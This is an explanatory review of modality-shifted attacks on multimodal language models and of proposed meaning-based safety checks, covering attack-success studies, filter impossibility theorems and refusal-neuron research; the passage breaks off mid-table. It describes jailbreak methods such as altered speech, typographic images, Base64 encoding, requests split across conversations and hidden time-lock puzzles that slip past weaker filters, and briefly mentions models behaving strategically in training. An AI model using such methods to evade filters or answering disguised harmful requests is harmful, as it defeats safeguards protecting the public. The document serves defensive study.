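# Safety checks based on meaning as a defence against attacks that change modality

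## What is a modality-shifted attack, and what has been proposed against it?

A modality-shifted attack is an attempt to get a harmful request answered by moving all or part of it out of plain text into another modality, or form of input. It targets multimodal models, which are language models that also accept images, audio or video, such as those behind ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, such as for help making a weapon, and often add separate filters that block harmful inputs and outputs. Much of this protection began with typed text. A model that refuses a typed question may answer the same question when it arrives as a recording or a picture.

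One proposed response is a safety check that judges a request by its meaning, whatever its form, so that the typed, spoken and pictured versions would all receive the same verdict. Researchers have suggested several ways to build one. A system could convert every input to text, compare its verdicts across modalities, or identify the purpose of a request before answering. It could also reuse the internal signal with which a model refuses text, or hand the decision to a separate model that reasons about the input. Any of these may work on the attacks its designers had in mind. It is harder to establish whether it works on a change of form they never considered, and this matters more because attackers choose the form.

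### How a multimodal model is built

Most multimodal models have three parts. An encoder turns an image or a recording into a series of vectors. A projection, usually a small neural network, converts those vectors into the format that the language backbone uses for pieces of text. The backbone, which began as a text model, then processes the converted vectors together with the typed words and writes the answer. *OmniSIFT* (2026) describes this as the typical layout for models that take both video and sound, with one encoder and one projection for each.

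Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a well-known open example. Its projection compresses each two-by-two block of visual features into one "visual token", a vector of the same size as those the backbone uses for text. The team first trained only the projection, with the encoder and backbone frozen, on about 67 billion tokens of captions, visual knowledge and text in images. It then trained all three parts together on more than two trillion tokens. The backbone could therefore already process language before it received any pictures, and the projection was trained to convert pictures into a format the backbone could use.

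Some developers have moved away from this order. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes one network trained end to end on text, images and sound. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) attributes its model's abilities to "native" training on all modalities.

Safety alignment is nonetheless commonly strongest in text, according to the survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026). One reason is that developers usually build the text model first. Another is that they can reuse text datasets and tools for other modalities, as OpenAI did when it tested how GPT-4o handled speech by running its existing text prompts through a speech synthesiser. Developers also have grounds to hope that what a backbone learns from text will carry over to other modalities. The Qwen Team fine-tuned its backbone on text alone at one stage and saw better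 reasoning on image tasks too, but this doesn't show that refusal carries over.

Evidence is mixed on whether models still refuse harmful requests when the modality changes. OpenAI found that GPT-4o's refusals transferred well from text to plain speech. *Text2VLM* (2025) found that small open models refused harmful prompts less often when the prompts were multimodal, most clearly for medical prompts. On its other datasets, the same models already refused few typed prompts, so their refusal rates had less room to fall.

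### Same request, encoded request, jointly harmful input

The simplest modality shift is to read a prompt aloud or photograph it. This is a meaning-preserving transformation, which changes the form of the input but not the request. An accurate transcript would recover the original prompt, which a text filter could then check as usual.

An attacker can also disguise the request with an encoding that the model can decode but a filter may not recognise. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits, as an example from text attacks. It treats every attack of this type as a transformation τ that turns a harmful prompt P into a new prompt P′. An image or a recording can also contain an encoded request, and Jain and colleagues describe attacks that spread one over two modalities. Transcribing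 the input is then not enough, because the transcript is still encoded, but undoing τ recovers the complete harmful request.

A jointly harmful input combines text and an image that are each harmless alone, with no harmful request hidden in either. Take the words "I want to fly" and a photo of a person standing on a rooftop. The words could be about flying lessons, and the photo could be a holiday picture. Together they may come from someone who is thinking of jumping, and "go for it" could be a terrible answer. This can happen without anyone intending an attack. *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (2024) built its test cases so that the text does not encourage unsafe behaviour by itself, but the text and image together are enough to infer it. *SIA* (2025), which proposes inferring a user's intent before answering, includes a similar example that pairs a person looking out over a city at dusk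 with the words "I want to experience another world".

The difference determines which defences can work. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes it using S for safe, U for unsafe, and subscripts for text and image. The rooftop case is S<sub>t</sub>S<sub>i</sub> → U, meaning that safe text and a safe image produce an unsafe whole. A picture of a harmful request beside a bland instruction is S<sub>t</sub>U<sub>i</sub> → U. A filter that inspects text and image separately can in principle catch the picture of a request, because the image itself is unsafe, but even a perfectly accurate one would miss the rooftop case, which can be detected only by judging the text and image together.

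Judging text and image together also risks overreaction. If the picture shows a hang-glider on a hillside instead of the rooftop, "I want to fly" deserves an encouraging reply. *ContraSafe-VL* (2026) builds training data on such contrasts, pairing one text with several images that call for different verdicts, because models both overlook dangerous visual context and read danger into harmless pictures. A plain safe/unsafe label also hides another kind of failure, an answer that is harmless but no help to a person in danger. *Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese* (2026) reports a case in which the typed question asked about jumping in front of a train, and the multimodal version used the word "this" with a picture of the train. Every open model gave a helpful response to the typed question and a useless one to the multimodal version. One apologised that it could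 not jump onto the train and advised boarding from the platform.

### How researchers measure attacks and checks

Suppose a service receives 1,000 inputs, of which 100 are unsafe and 900 are harmless. A safety check flags 80 of the unsafe inputs and 45 of the harmless ones. Its recall, the share of unsafe inputs that it flags, is 80%. Its false positive rate, the share of harmless inputs that it wrongly flags, is 45 out of 900, or 5%. The other 20 unsafe inputs reach the model, which refuses 5 and gives harmful answers to 15. Unlike recall, the attack success rate measures the whole system, and here it is 15 of the 100 unsafe inputs, or 15%.

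The rarer attacks are, the more false alarms a check with a 5% false positive rate raises for each attack it catches. If only 10 of the 1,000 inputs were unsafe, the same check would raise about 50 false alarms and catch 8 attacks.

Attack success rates need more care than their simplicity suggests. Someone must decide whether each answer counts as harmful, and in most studies that judge is another language model with error rates of its own. Chouldechova and colleagues give the relation, here for one try per prompt:

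measured rate = (judge's recall × true rate) + (judge's false positive rate × (1 − true rate))

In their example, two systems both fail 50% of the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. But it overcounts failures for one system and undercounts them for the other, so the first appears to fail 60% of the time and the second 46%. The measured success rate of an attack also depends on the number of tries. A prompt with a 1% chance of succeeding on each try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. When the same researchers sent unaltered harmful prompts to an older Llama model 50 times each, at a setting that makes answers vary a lot, 83% of the prompts succeeded at least once.

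### The October 2025 experiments

*Beyond Text* (Kumar, Jena and colleagues, 2025) is a prominent source of the call for safety checks based on meaning. It tested 1,900 prompts on seven models of that time. The counts fit a set of 190 harmful requests, each presented in one typed version, three image versions and six spoken versions. The image versions changed how written words appeared, or divided a request between text and picture. The spoken versions used a synthetic voice, either plain or with the sound altered in a simple way. A person could still follow the altered versions, and producing them took little skill. Four models received the images (two versions of Llama 4, GLM-4.5V and GPT-4o) and three received the audio (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and an audio version of GPT-4o). GPT-4.1 judged the answers.

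Typed requests almost never succeeded. After a change of form, the results depended heavily on the subject and on the model:

| Subject | Requests | Success as images | Success as altered speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| General harm | 60 | up to 41% (Llama 4) | below 10% for most alterations |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 100 | up to 89% (Llama 4); peaks of 17–24% for GLM-4.5V and GPT-4o | about 75% (Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o audio) |
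| Child sexual exploitation | 30 | 3–9% (Llama 4) | up to 63% (Gemini 2.5 Pro); below 25% for the other two |

Attacks using unaltered synthetic speech mostly failed, which agrees with OpenAI's earlier findings for GPT-4o. The exception was again the chemical-to-nuclear group, where they succeeded 19% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 25% against GPT-4o audio.

Ordinary judging errors are unlikely to explain a jump from almost nothing to 75% or more. The near-zero figure for typed prompts suggests that GPT-4.1 seldom misclassified refusals as harmful answers. It could still have made more errors on responses to altered inputs, because a model that partly mishears a request may produce confident but useless text, and Chouldechova and colleagues cite evidence that judges tend to count such text as a success. Those errors could change the smaller differences in the table.

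There are better reasons to be cautious about the exact numbers. Kumar and colleagues left out of the test set types of sample that had worked poorly on the models under test, which raises the success rates. The exploitation category has only 30 requests, so its 63% is 19 successes. Several of the paper's broader comparisons also do not hold. It describes Llama 4 as weak on images and strong on audio, and Gemini as the reverse, but Llama 4 received no audio and Gemini no images. It contrasts GPT-4o's 0% on text with 74% on audio, but the two figures come from different releases of the model. It also reports success above 70% "across all models" for the chemical-to-nuclear group, but its own results for two of the seven models peak at 17–24%.

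All six researchers work for Enkrypt AI, which sells guardrails against voice and image attacks, so they have an interest in alarming results. That does not make the results false, and *Text2VLM* also reports that refusals weaken outside text, but it is a reason to trust the measurements more than the researchers' descriptions of them.

### Do the results show pattern matching?

Kumar and colleagues conclude that current systems rely on "acoustic pattern matching rather than semantic understanding", and their main recommendation is that multimodal safety shift towards reasoning at the level of meaning. But they measured only outcomes, using a judge to label the answer to each prompt. At least three different faults would produce the same results. The model may fail to recover the request from the altered input. It may recover the request but fail to connect it with the reasons for refusing.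 Or many of the refusals of typed prompts may have come from an external text filter that the altered input never triggered.

The first of these fits the data badly. A model has to extract a spoken request from the sound to give a harmful answer to it, so if the answers were as harmful as the judge found, the models had understood the requests.

The paper's breakdown of answers from Llama-4-Scout, one of the two Llama 4 models, supports the same conclusion. Of 760 text and image prompts, 305 succeeded. The judge classed 155 of the resulting answers as instructions with a warning and another 13 as compliance with moralising, so 168 of the 305, more than half, contained some sign that the request was dangerous. The model would have had little reason to add a warning if it had missed the meaning altogether.

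Success also varied by subject, which would be surprising if the sound alone decided the outcome. The same alterations to the sound succeeded about three times in four on chemical-to-nuclear requests but mostly failed on general harm. Uneven safety training is a likelier explanation. Kumar and colleagues suggest this too, attributing the models' resistance on general harm to extensive training that does not extend to specialised fields.

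They may be making a weaker claim, that the models understand requests well enough and only the refusal rests on surface patterns. The results are consistent with this, but showing it would require looking inside the models or running an experiment that varied meaning and form separately. The results do support the narrower conclusion that refusal in these models depended on the form of a request as well as its content, which is enough to make a check on meaning worth trying. It is still unclear whether such a check has to teach a model something it does not grasp, or only has to connect what it already grasps to a refusal.

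### The four proposed defences

Kumar and colleagues suggest four defences, and tested none of them. A footnote leaves that to future work.

A cross-modal consistency check would compare how a system judges the same content in different modalities. If the system answers a recording but refuses its transcript, the disagreement may reveal an attack. Anomaly detection would look for statistical traces of alteration in audio or images. Broader safety training would add attacks in other modalities to the examples that teach a model to refuse, and would penalise the model for treating the same request differently across modalities. Input standardisation, or canonicalisation, would convert inputs to one standard form before checking them, for instance by evening out the sound of a recording or by extracting the text from an image and rendering it again.

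They acknowledge that these defences have drawbacks. Running a request through the system in several modalities multiplies the computation, so a provider might reserve it for high-risk content. Aggressive filtering may block people with disabilities or speakers of non-standard dialects, whose ordinary speech can resemble a manipulated recording. Training on attacks can make a model refuse harmless requests that look like them. No training set can cover all the possible alterations either, a problem that checking meaning was supposed to remove.

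The four proposed defences also fall short of the semantic reasoning called for just before them. Anomaly detection looks for signs of tampering rather than considering meaning, and a new alteration may leave different signs or none. Standardisation strips away form so that an existing check can run, so it is only as good as that check. The consistency check and the broader training come closer, since both require the same verdict on the same content. But all four address the attacks in the experiments, where every prompt began as harmful text. An ordinary photo of a person on a rooftop has no tampering to detect and no text to extract, and a faithful transcript of a recording of "I want to fly" is as harmless as the recording.

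## What would a safety check on meaning have to do, and is it possible in principle?

Let f be a safety check that takes an input x, in any modality or mixture of modalities, and returns "allow" or "block". Let T be a meaning-preserving transformation, such as reading a typed question aloud. A check on meaning has to satisfy

f(T(x)) = f(x)

for every input x and every such T.

This condition is called invariance, and it does not make a check useful on its own, because a check that blocks everything satisfies it, and so does one that allows everything. On the 100 unsafe and 900 harmless inputs of the earlier example, a check that blocks everything would have a recall of 100% and a false positive rate of 100%. So f must also separate inputs whose meanings differ, at least where the difference matters for safety. Requests for a soup recipe and a bread recipe can get the same verdict, but "I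 want to fly" should get a different verdict beside an image of a person on a rooftop than beside an image of a hang-glider.

Invariance becomes valuable once a check works in one modality. An invariant check gives a request the same verdict whether it is typed, spoken or photographed, so both its correct verdicts and its mistakes carry over from text to the other modalities. A developer could measure accuracy on text, where test data is plentiful, and rely on the result elsewhere. Real checks are not fully invariant even within text. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports that a small paraphrase can flip the verdict of a guard model, a separate model that labels inputs or outputs as safe or unsafe.

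The invariance condition also assumes a fixed policy. *OMNIGUARD* (Zhu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) defines its guard model for text, images, video and audio as a function f(x | G), where G is a set of safety guidelines. A question about drug doses might pass under a hospital's guidelines and fail under those of a homework service for children. That doesn't violate invariance, because only the policy changed.

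### From input to action in five steps

To respond well, a system has to recover the content of an input, combine its parts, infer what the person wants, apply a policy, and act on the decision. In the rooftop example from Zhu and colleagues, the system can fail at any of these steps.

*Recovering the content* means extracting the words "I want to fly" from the text or audio, and a person standing on a rooftop from the photo. If the image encoder captures the skyline but misses the person, the user gets a reply about flying lessons.

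*Combining the parts* means treating the words and the photo as one message, in which the speaker may be the person on the roof. A system that fails to do this gives the same cheerful reply, even though it describes the rooftop correctly when asked what the photo shows. Zhu and colleagues give a second example, in which the question "How to overcome obstacles" accompanies a video of police on patrol. The words alone could be a request for self-help advice, but the video suggests that the obstacles are the police.

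*Inferring what the person wants* is uncertain even when the system can see all of the input. The rooftop message may be a caption for a holiday picture, and the question about obstacles may come from someone writing a thriller. A system that settles on the holiday reading too quickly might help a suicidal person improve a caption, while assuming suicidal intent too readily will lead it to treat hang-glider pilots as suicidal.

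*Applying the policy* means deciding what to do about that uncertainty. Suppose the system estimates a one in ten chance that the person is in danger. A policy that forbids only requests for methods of self-harm would let the message through, because it contains no such request. Under a better policy, a one in ten chance would be enough for the system to ask whether the person is all right, since asking does little harm.

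*Acting on the verdict* can still fail even if everything else has worked. The system may label the message unsafe and return a stock refusal, which doesn't help a person on a roof. A benchmark that counts refusals would record this as a success.

A cheerful reply could therefore come from a failure at any of the first four steps, and a researcher who collects only final answers can't tell which. The system's intermediate results, which are its description of the photo, its guess at the person's purpose and the rule it applied, help narrow down where the failure occurred. Zhu and colleagues' guard model provides some of this information by naming the policy categories that an input violates and writing a short explanation. Final answers sometimes help too. For example, the warnings that Llama-4-Scout attached to harmful instructions suggest a fault in one of the last two steps.

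### When do two inputs mean the same thing?

Invariance applies only to transformations that preserve meaning, so someone has to decide which ones do. Reading a typed question aloud in a flat synthetic voice clearly preserves its meaning. Transcribing speech is harder to classify. If one person says "I want to fly" while laughing on the way to an airport, and another says it through tears, the transcripts are identical. The first transcript loses almost nothing, but the second leaves out the crying, which is the most important part of the recording. Whether a transformation preserves meaning can therefore depend on the input as well as on the transformation.

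Layout causes similar problems. In a table of medicines, the columns show which dose belongs to which drug, and a program that extracts the words in the wrong order can turn a safe instruction into a dangerous one. A line through a sentence cancels it. Context also changes meaning, so "how do I get rid of this?" means one thing beside a photo of a stain and another beside a photo of a neighbour's dog.

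Defining "same meaning" as "same words" ignores all of this. Defining it as "deserves the same verdict" is circular, because an invariant check would then be one that treats alike the inputs it ought to treat alike, and testing it would require already having the right verdicts. A more useful test is whether the same answer would serve both people. A list of flying schools would serve the laughing speaker but not the one in tears. But applying this test requires judging what each person wants, which is one of the five steps the check itself has to perform. In practice, people have to make that judgement for the test data, and they will disagree about some cases.

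A series of slight rewordings can also lead from a harmful question to a harmless one, even though most readers would accept each neighbouring pair as the same request. A check that gave every neighbouring pair the same verdict would give both ends the same verdict, so any useful check must change its verdict somewhere along the series. Its designers can only try to put that change where few real requests fall.

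Meaning also depends on the reader. A request encoded in Base64 has meaning only for a model that can decode it. The arguments that a check on meaning is impossible in principle rely heavily on this dependence.

### Can an algorithm decide what is harmful?

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) gives three arguments that no system can reliably filter a language model's inputs and outputs by meaning. Each argument has its own assumptions.

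One limit concerns text that describes a computer program. If a policy allows some program behaviours and forbids others, then by Rice's theorem, a result from 1953, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether the policy allows it. The usual proof uses the halting problem. For any program A, we can build a program B that runs A to the end and then does something forbidden. B does the forbidden thing only if A finishes, so a perfect check on B would reveal whether A ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program.

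The theorem assumes unlimited memory and inputs of any length. Glukhov and colleagues concede that real computers have neither, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them, but they cite the long struggle to detect computer viruses as evidence that the problem is still hard in practice. The theorem rules out a check that is always right, but it allows one that blocks every program it cannot analyse, even though this blocks some harmless ones. It also does not apply to the many harmful requests that involve no program, such as a spoken request for instructions to make a weapon.

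Their second argument, which concerns checks on a model's output, does cover texts of limited length. Glukhov and colleagues assume that the model can apply any reversible transformation the user specifies to its answer. The check receives only the transformed answer and has no information about which transformations the user can reverse. They also require a strong form of invariance: if an answer is forbidden, so is every transformed version that the user can turn back into it. Under these conditions, the check must either forbid every answer or permit every answer, which makes it useless.

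The proof starts by supposing that the check permits a soup recipe and forbids a set of weapon instructions. Some reversible transformation swaps the two texts. A reader who knows the transformation could recover the weapon instructions from the recipe, so invariance requires the check to forbid the recipe too. This contradicts the starting assumption, and the same reasoning applies to any permitted text.

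Forbidding every output that could be a harmful one in disguise is reasonable for someone who wants a guarantee, but far too strict for anyone else. A reader who knows that a particular soup recipe stands for particular weapon instructions already has the instructions, so they learn nothing from the model. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker would need a transformation they could use without knowing the answer in advance. Many such transformations produce text that looks nothing like a recipe, which a check could treat as suspicious. The theorem still shows that no useful check can be invariant under *every* reversible transformation, so the requirement at the start of this section can be met only for a narrower class, such as changes of form that the model and its users can plausibly undo.

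The theorem also does not cover checks on inputs, checks that examine the prompt and the answer together, or checks that use the model's internal activations, as Glukhov and colleagues note. Modality-shifted attacks act on the input, so for these attacks the theorem is mainly a warning against requiring too much invariance.

### Harmful wholes from permitted parts

Glukhov and colleagues' third argument concerns an attack that requires no disguise. A complex text consists of simpler parts and a structure that joins them. A user who knows the structure can ask for the parts in separate conversations, where each is harmless on its own, and assemble them elsewhere. Their main example is malicious software, whose individual functions often have ordinary uses. A check that examines one conversation at a time may judge every part correctly and still fail to detect the harmful text they form together.

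An attack whose parts arrive in separate conversations is harder to catch than the rooftop example, where the words and the photo arrive together and a good enough check can combine them. A check confined to one conversation cannot combine parts from several, however well it understands what it receives. Even within one conversation, present systems struggle to keep track across turns. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) compares them with robot controllers, which engineers can design to provably keep a robot in a safe state if it starts in one. Safety classifiers that judge one output at a time offer no such guarantee over a series of turns.

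The argument weakens as the parts get smaller. Every forbidden text consists of permitted letters, but a user who knows which letters to ask for, and in what order, already has the text. The danger is greatest where the parts are hard to produce and the structure is easy to learn. Glukhov and colleagues say the risk needs assessing case by case. They conclude that developers should treat harmful use as a security problem, with access controls and monitoring of users, instead of expecting a better classifier to solve it. Monitoring could connect requests across conversations, with some loss of privacy, but only if the requests come from one identifiable user.

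### Can a weaker filter protect a stronger model?

Companies usually want a safety filter to use little computing power, because it runs on every request. Zhu and colleagues' guard models have 3 and 7 billion parameters, far fewer than many of the models they might protect. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that a filter can't be guaranteed to work when it has so much less computing power than the model it protects.

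One impossibility theorem concerns an untrusted model and a filter that decides which prompts reach it. Developers may query the model while training the filter, but the filter has no access to the model's internal workings. The filter must also let through nearly all prompts from some varied source of innocent ones, so it can't simply block everything. The theorem is that, for any such source, there exist a model and a source of adversarial prompts such that the adversarial prompts make the model produce harmful output, and no filter that runs significantly faster than the model can tell them from the innocent prompts.

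The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a cryptographic tool that Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner introduced in 1996. A sender can make the puzzle quickly, but anyone else needs a long series of steps to solve it. Extra processors do not help because each step depends on the one before. In the original version, the solver squares a number t times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by n, the product of two secret primes.

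To see how the shortcut works, let n be 33, which is 3 × 11, and square 2 five times, keeping only the remainder after division by 33. The remainders are 4, 16, 25, 31 and 4, so the solution is 4. Five squarings amount to raising 2 to the power 32. Someone who knows the primes can multiply 3 − 1 by 11 − 1 to get 20, and replace the exponent 32 with 12, its remainder after division by 20. This gives the same answer, since 2<sup>12</sup> is 4,096, which also leaves a remainder of 4. The shortcut saves no work in this small example, but it saves nearly all of it when n is hundreds of digits long and there are a billion squarings.

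In the proof, the adversary locks a harmful request inside such a puzzle and hides the puzzle in text that is statistically almost identical to innocent prompts. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle, but the filter doesn't. Of the five steps, the filter fails at recovering the content, and no ability to recognise harm can make up for that.

Ball and colleagues prove several related results under different assumptions:

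| Filter | Conditions | Which filters fail |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks prompts | Time-lock puzzles exist | Those significantly faster than the model |
| Blocks prompts | Model and attacker share a secret key; one-way functions exist | All that run in polynomial time |
| Blocks prompts | Attacker uses the model's public key; public-key encryption exists | All that run in polynomial time |
| Blocks outputs | Time-lock puzzles exist | All efficient filters, including some that run longer than the model |
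| Rewrites prompts | A watermark survives the filter's edits | Efficient filters limited to those edits |

A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to reverse. "Polynomial time" is the usual theoretical standard for a feasible computation, and it includes filters much slower than the model. The last row applies to canonicalisation. If hidden content can survive every edit that preserves the visible meaning, rewriting the prompt does not remove it. It is far from established that hidden content can do this, since Ball and colleagues say that fully provable watermarking is still beyond the state of the art.

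All these theorems show only that at least one troublesome model exists. The models in the proofs look for hidden puzzles or keys in their prompts and obey what they find, which no developer would want and ordinary training gives no obvious reason to expect. Ball and colleagues call this behaviour contrived, but they point out that contrived weaknesses have become real before, citing a 2016 attack on Ethereum contracts that cost more than $60 million, and that experiments have found models behaving strategically during training. These examples justify caution about a model that its owners do not trust, but they are little help in estimating how often a filter would fail on a model that merely has uneven safety training, like those in the October 2025 experiments.

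The assumption that the filter is weaker than the model is also open to question. Ball and colleagues defend it by asking why anyone with an equally capable filter would not use it as the model, and who would then ensure that the filter was safe. But a company might be willing to pay to run two equally capable systems on high-risk requests, and systems trained separately may fail on different inputs. The main theorem does not apply to that arrangement, and the results do not cover a check with access to the model's internals. Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside the model cannot provide safety by themselves. This supports building judgement into the model more than it supports giving up on checking meaning.

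### Do the cryptographic assumptions still hold?

Nobody has proved that time-lock puzzles are secure. *Optimization Modulo Integer Linear-Exponential Programs* (2025) states the assumption behind the original version as a conjecture: without the secret primes, no method is substantially faster than squaring step by step. Anyone who could factor n would have the shortcut, so the conjecture can be true only if factoring is hard. Even if it is, someone might find a faster method that doesn't involve factoring.

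Factoring has become easier in 2026. Numbers that are the product of two large primes also underlie RSA, a widely used encryption system, and researchers measure progress by the largest RSA number factored so far. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that the record reached 896 bits in September and that ordinary computers still cannot factor 2,048-bit numbers. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in November AI agents and cryptographers found more efficient attacks on 1,024-bit keys, while keys of 2,048 bits or more remained secure. Neither result undermines the theorem, since the puzzle's maker can choose a larger n.

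Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) raised a more serious question in the first days of December, when they announced that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the systems, but said that the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from the US government's related advice that the weakness lies in 256-bit elliptic curves, a different kind of cryptography from RSA, and notes that the advice still accepts RSA as a stopgap. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because earlier government guidance already recommended the same alternatives. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is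 not a threat, cryptographers say*, reported that rumours of a break in RSA were false, but that article appeared on December 1, before the government's announcement. The public evidence therefore gives no sign that the RSA puzzle has been broken, but it does not rule out a weakness that the companies have kept private.

A large quantum computer would break the RSA puzzle, but none yet exists. Ananth and Lin (2026), in *Quantum Time-Lock Puzzles in the Quantum Random Oracle Model*, list several alternatives based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Each also assumes that some computations cannot be sped up by working in parallel. In November, Anthropic published a quantum attack on lattices with extra algebraic structure. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, the attack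 would take vastly more computation than earlier ones against the current standards. It matters because security would grow more slowly than expected as the structured parts got larger. The group saw the findings as evidence for the security of unstructured lattices, on which some of the puzzles rely.

The results with shared or public keys rest on assumptions that would be harder to disprove. They need only some one-way function or some secure form of public-key encryption, so they would still hold if RSA were broken. There are fewer known alternatives for building time-lock puzzles. Ananth and Lin note that nobody knows how to build ordinary ones from the simpler tools of secret-key cryptography alone.

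In December, Shafi Goldwasser, one of the researchers behind the filter theorems, argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that, on present evidence, the mathematical foundations of digital security are not crumbling. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the cryptographers' assessment of the lattice results supports the same conclusion. For now the assumptions behind the theorems stand, though the RSA assumption is less certain than it was a year ago. If it failed, one proof that weak filters can fail would no longer hold, but that would not show that any filter works.

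### From worst cases to error rates

An impossibility theorem of this kind does not rule out a very good check. If one unsafe input in a thousand belonged to a class that no filter could detect, recall could still reach 99.9%. The theorems allow the check in the earlier example, with 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate, and would also allow one with 99% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate. Whether the undetectable inputs matter depends on who can produce them. A rare failure that only a skilled cryptographer with a specially built model can trigger is less worrying than one that anyone with a phone can trigger.

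Ordinary measurements are limited too, because they don't guarantee how well a check will perform on new kinds of attack. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) restates the standard result in learning theory that the gap between a classifier's error on its training examples and its true error shrinks roughly in proportion to √(h log(n) / n), where n is the number of examples and h measures the classifier's flexibility. More data narrows the gap only for inputs from the same distribution as the training examples. An attacker who invents a new change of form supplies inputs from a different distribution, so the bound no longer applies.

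Formal verification tries to cover a whole region of possible inputs instead of a sample. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) applied it to three guard classifiers for toxic text, built on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. It defined regions of harmful content as boxes in a space of many dimensions and tested whether each classifier would flag every point inside. All three failed for every configuration of the boxes. But a classifier fails if it misses a single point, even one that does not correspond to any sentence a person could write, so the result does not show how often the classifiers would miss real toxic text. That rate has to be measured, and a low error rate on plain speech and photographed text does not guarantee a low one on a form that nobody has tested.

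## Why does a refusal learned on text fail on images and speech?

Researchers first explained this kind of failure in text-only models. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) argued in *Jailbroken* that a model's abilities generalise further than its safety training, which they called mismatched generalisation. A model learns its abilities from an enormous variety of text, but learns to refuse from a much smaller and narrower set of examples. An attacker can therefore put a request in a form that the model understands but has never learned to refuse.

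Wei and colleagues' clearest example was Base64. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 3% of their 32 harmful prompts in plain text, but to 34% when they encoded the prompts and asked for encoded answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a less capable model, stayed at 3%, mainly because it couldn't decode the prompts, and 91% of its answers were too confused to classify. GPT-4's ability to decode them made it more vulnerable. Wei and colleagues concluded that making models larger would not solve the problem by itself, since every new ability gives safety training more to cover. They also argued that a filter that can't decode Base64 can't flag a request written in it, an informal version of the point about weak filters that Ball and colleagues later proved.

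The evidence for this explanation was indirect because the researchers had no access to the models' internals. But *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) still applies it to attacks that combine several techniques that a model can resist individually.

The explanation extends to multimodal models, because the captions that developers use to train the projection give the model little practice in refusing. Such a model would probably understand a request shown in an image and answer it instead of refusing. The explanation does not show where inside the model the link between understanding and refusal is missing. Finding out requires looking at the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input.

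### Finding the neurons that cause refusal

In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined ten models with 2 to 32 billion parameters that take text and images. Six attach an image encoder to an existing text model, and the other four are described by their developers as natively multimodal. A "neuron" in this study is a single number that the language backbone computes at a particular place in one of its layers. Each model has roughly a million neurons.

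The researchers first looked for correlations. They gave each model 900 harmful and 900 harmless typed requests, and kept the harmful requests that the model refused and the harmless ones that it answered. They then picked out the neurons whose values differed most between the two groups, about 2,000 per model.

To find which of these neurons helped cause refusals, Li and colleagues tested the 500 strongest candidates. They replaced one neuron's value at a time with its average over harmless requests and measured how much this lowered the probability that the model's answer would open with a refusal. They counted a neuron only if its effect clearly exceeded the typical effect of 300 control neurons. Because other neurons can take over when the main ones stop working, they then held all the confirmed neurons at their harmless-request averages and searched twice more. The three rounds found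 76, 22 and 7 neurons in Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

The models had between 48 and 130 of these text safety neurons, averaging 88, or about one in ten thousand neurons. Disabling them all cut the refusal rate for harmful requests by 9 to 33 percentage points on new requests from the same sources, and by 2 to 21 points on requests from a different dataset. Scores barely changed for the seven models given a general knowledge test.

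On a third set of harmful requests, which came with various images or none, disabling these neurons cut the refusal rate by an average of 43 points, ranging from 8 for Qwen3.5-9B to 87 for Qwen3-VL-2B. Refusal therefore depends almost entirely on these neurons in some models and only slightly in others. In Qwen3.5-9B, disabling them mainly removed stock phrases such as "I cannot", but the model still refused in other words.

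Li and colleagues then repeated the search with 2,417 harmful and 2,417 harmless images. They paired every image with the same neutral request about the activity it showed, so only the picture could indicate harm. This search covered more of the network than the text search but found only 0 to 9 neurons per model. Disabling them cut refusals of similar images by up to 40 points and had little effect on images from other sources. The neurons probably respond to features specific to the images used in the search, especially since one dataset supplied 82.5% of the harmful ones.

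Disabling the text neurons also reduced refusals when a harmful picture accompanied the neutral request, by 20 points on average. Disabling the visual neurons raised refusals in some models and lowered them in others. This suggests that the models have one main route to refusal, which typed requests trigger more reliably than pictures do. The natively multimodal models showed the same imbalance, so attaching an encoder to a finished text model can't be the whole cause. A shortage of images in safety training could explain the imbalance in both kinds of model, as mismatched generalisation would predict, but the study did not test this.

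### Five directions or fifty?

The activations in one layer form a vector, and a direction in that space can separate harmful from harmless inputs even when no single neuron does. Li and colleagues found the directions that best separated the two groups, removed them from the activations, and counted how many fewer answers contained a stock refusal phrase. They conclude that text safety fits in about 5 directions, while visual safety needs at least 50. Their fullest results are for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, where they also removed random directions for comparison:

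| Directions removed | Text: change in refusals | Text: random directions | Images: change in refusals | Images: random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
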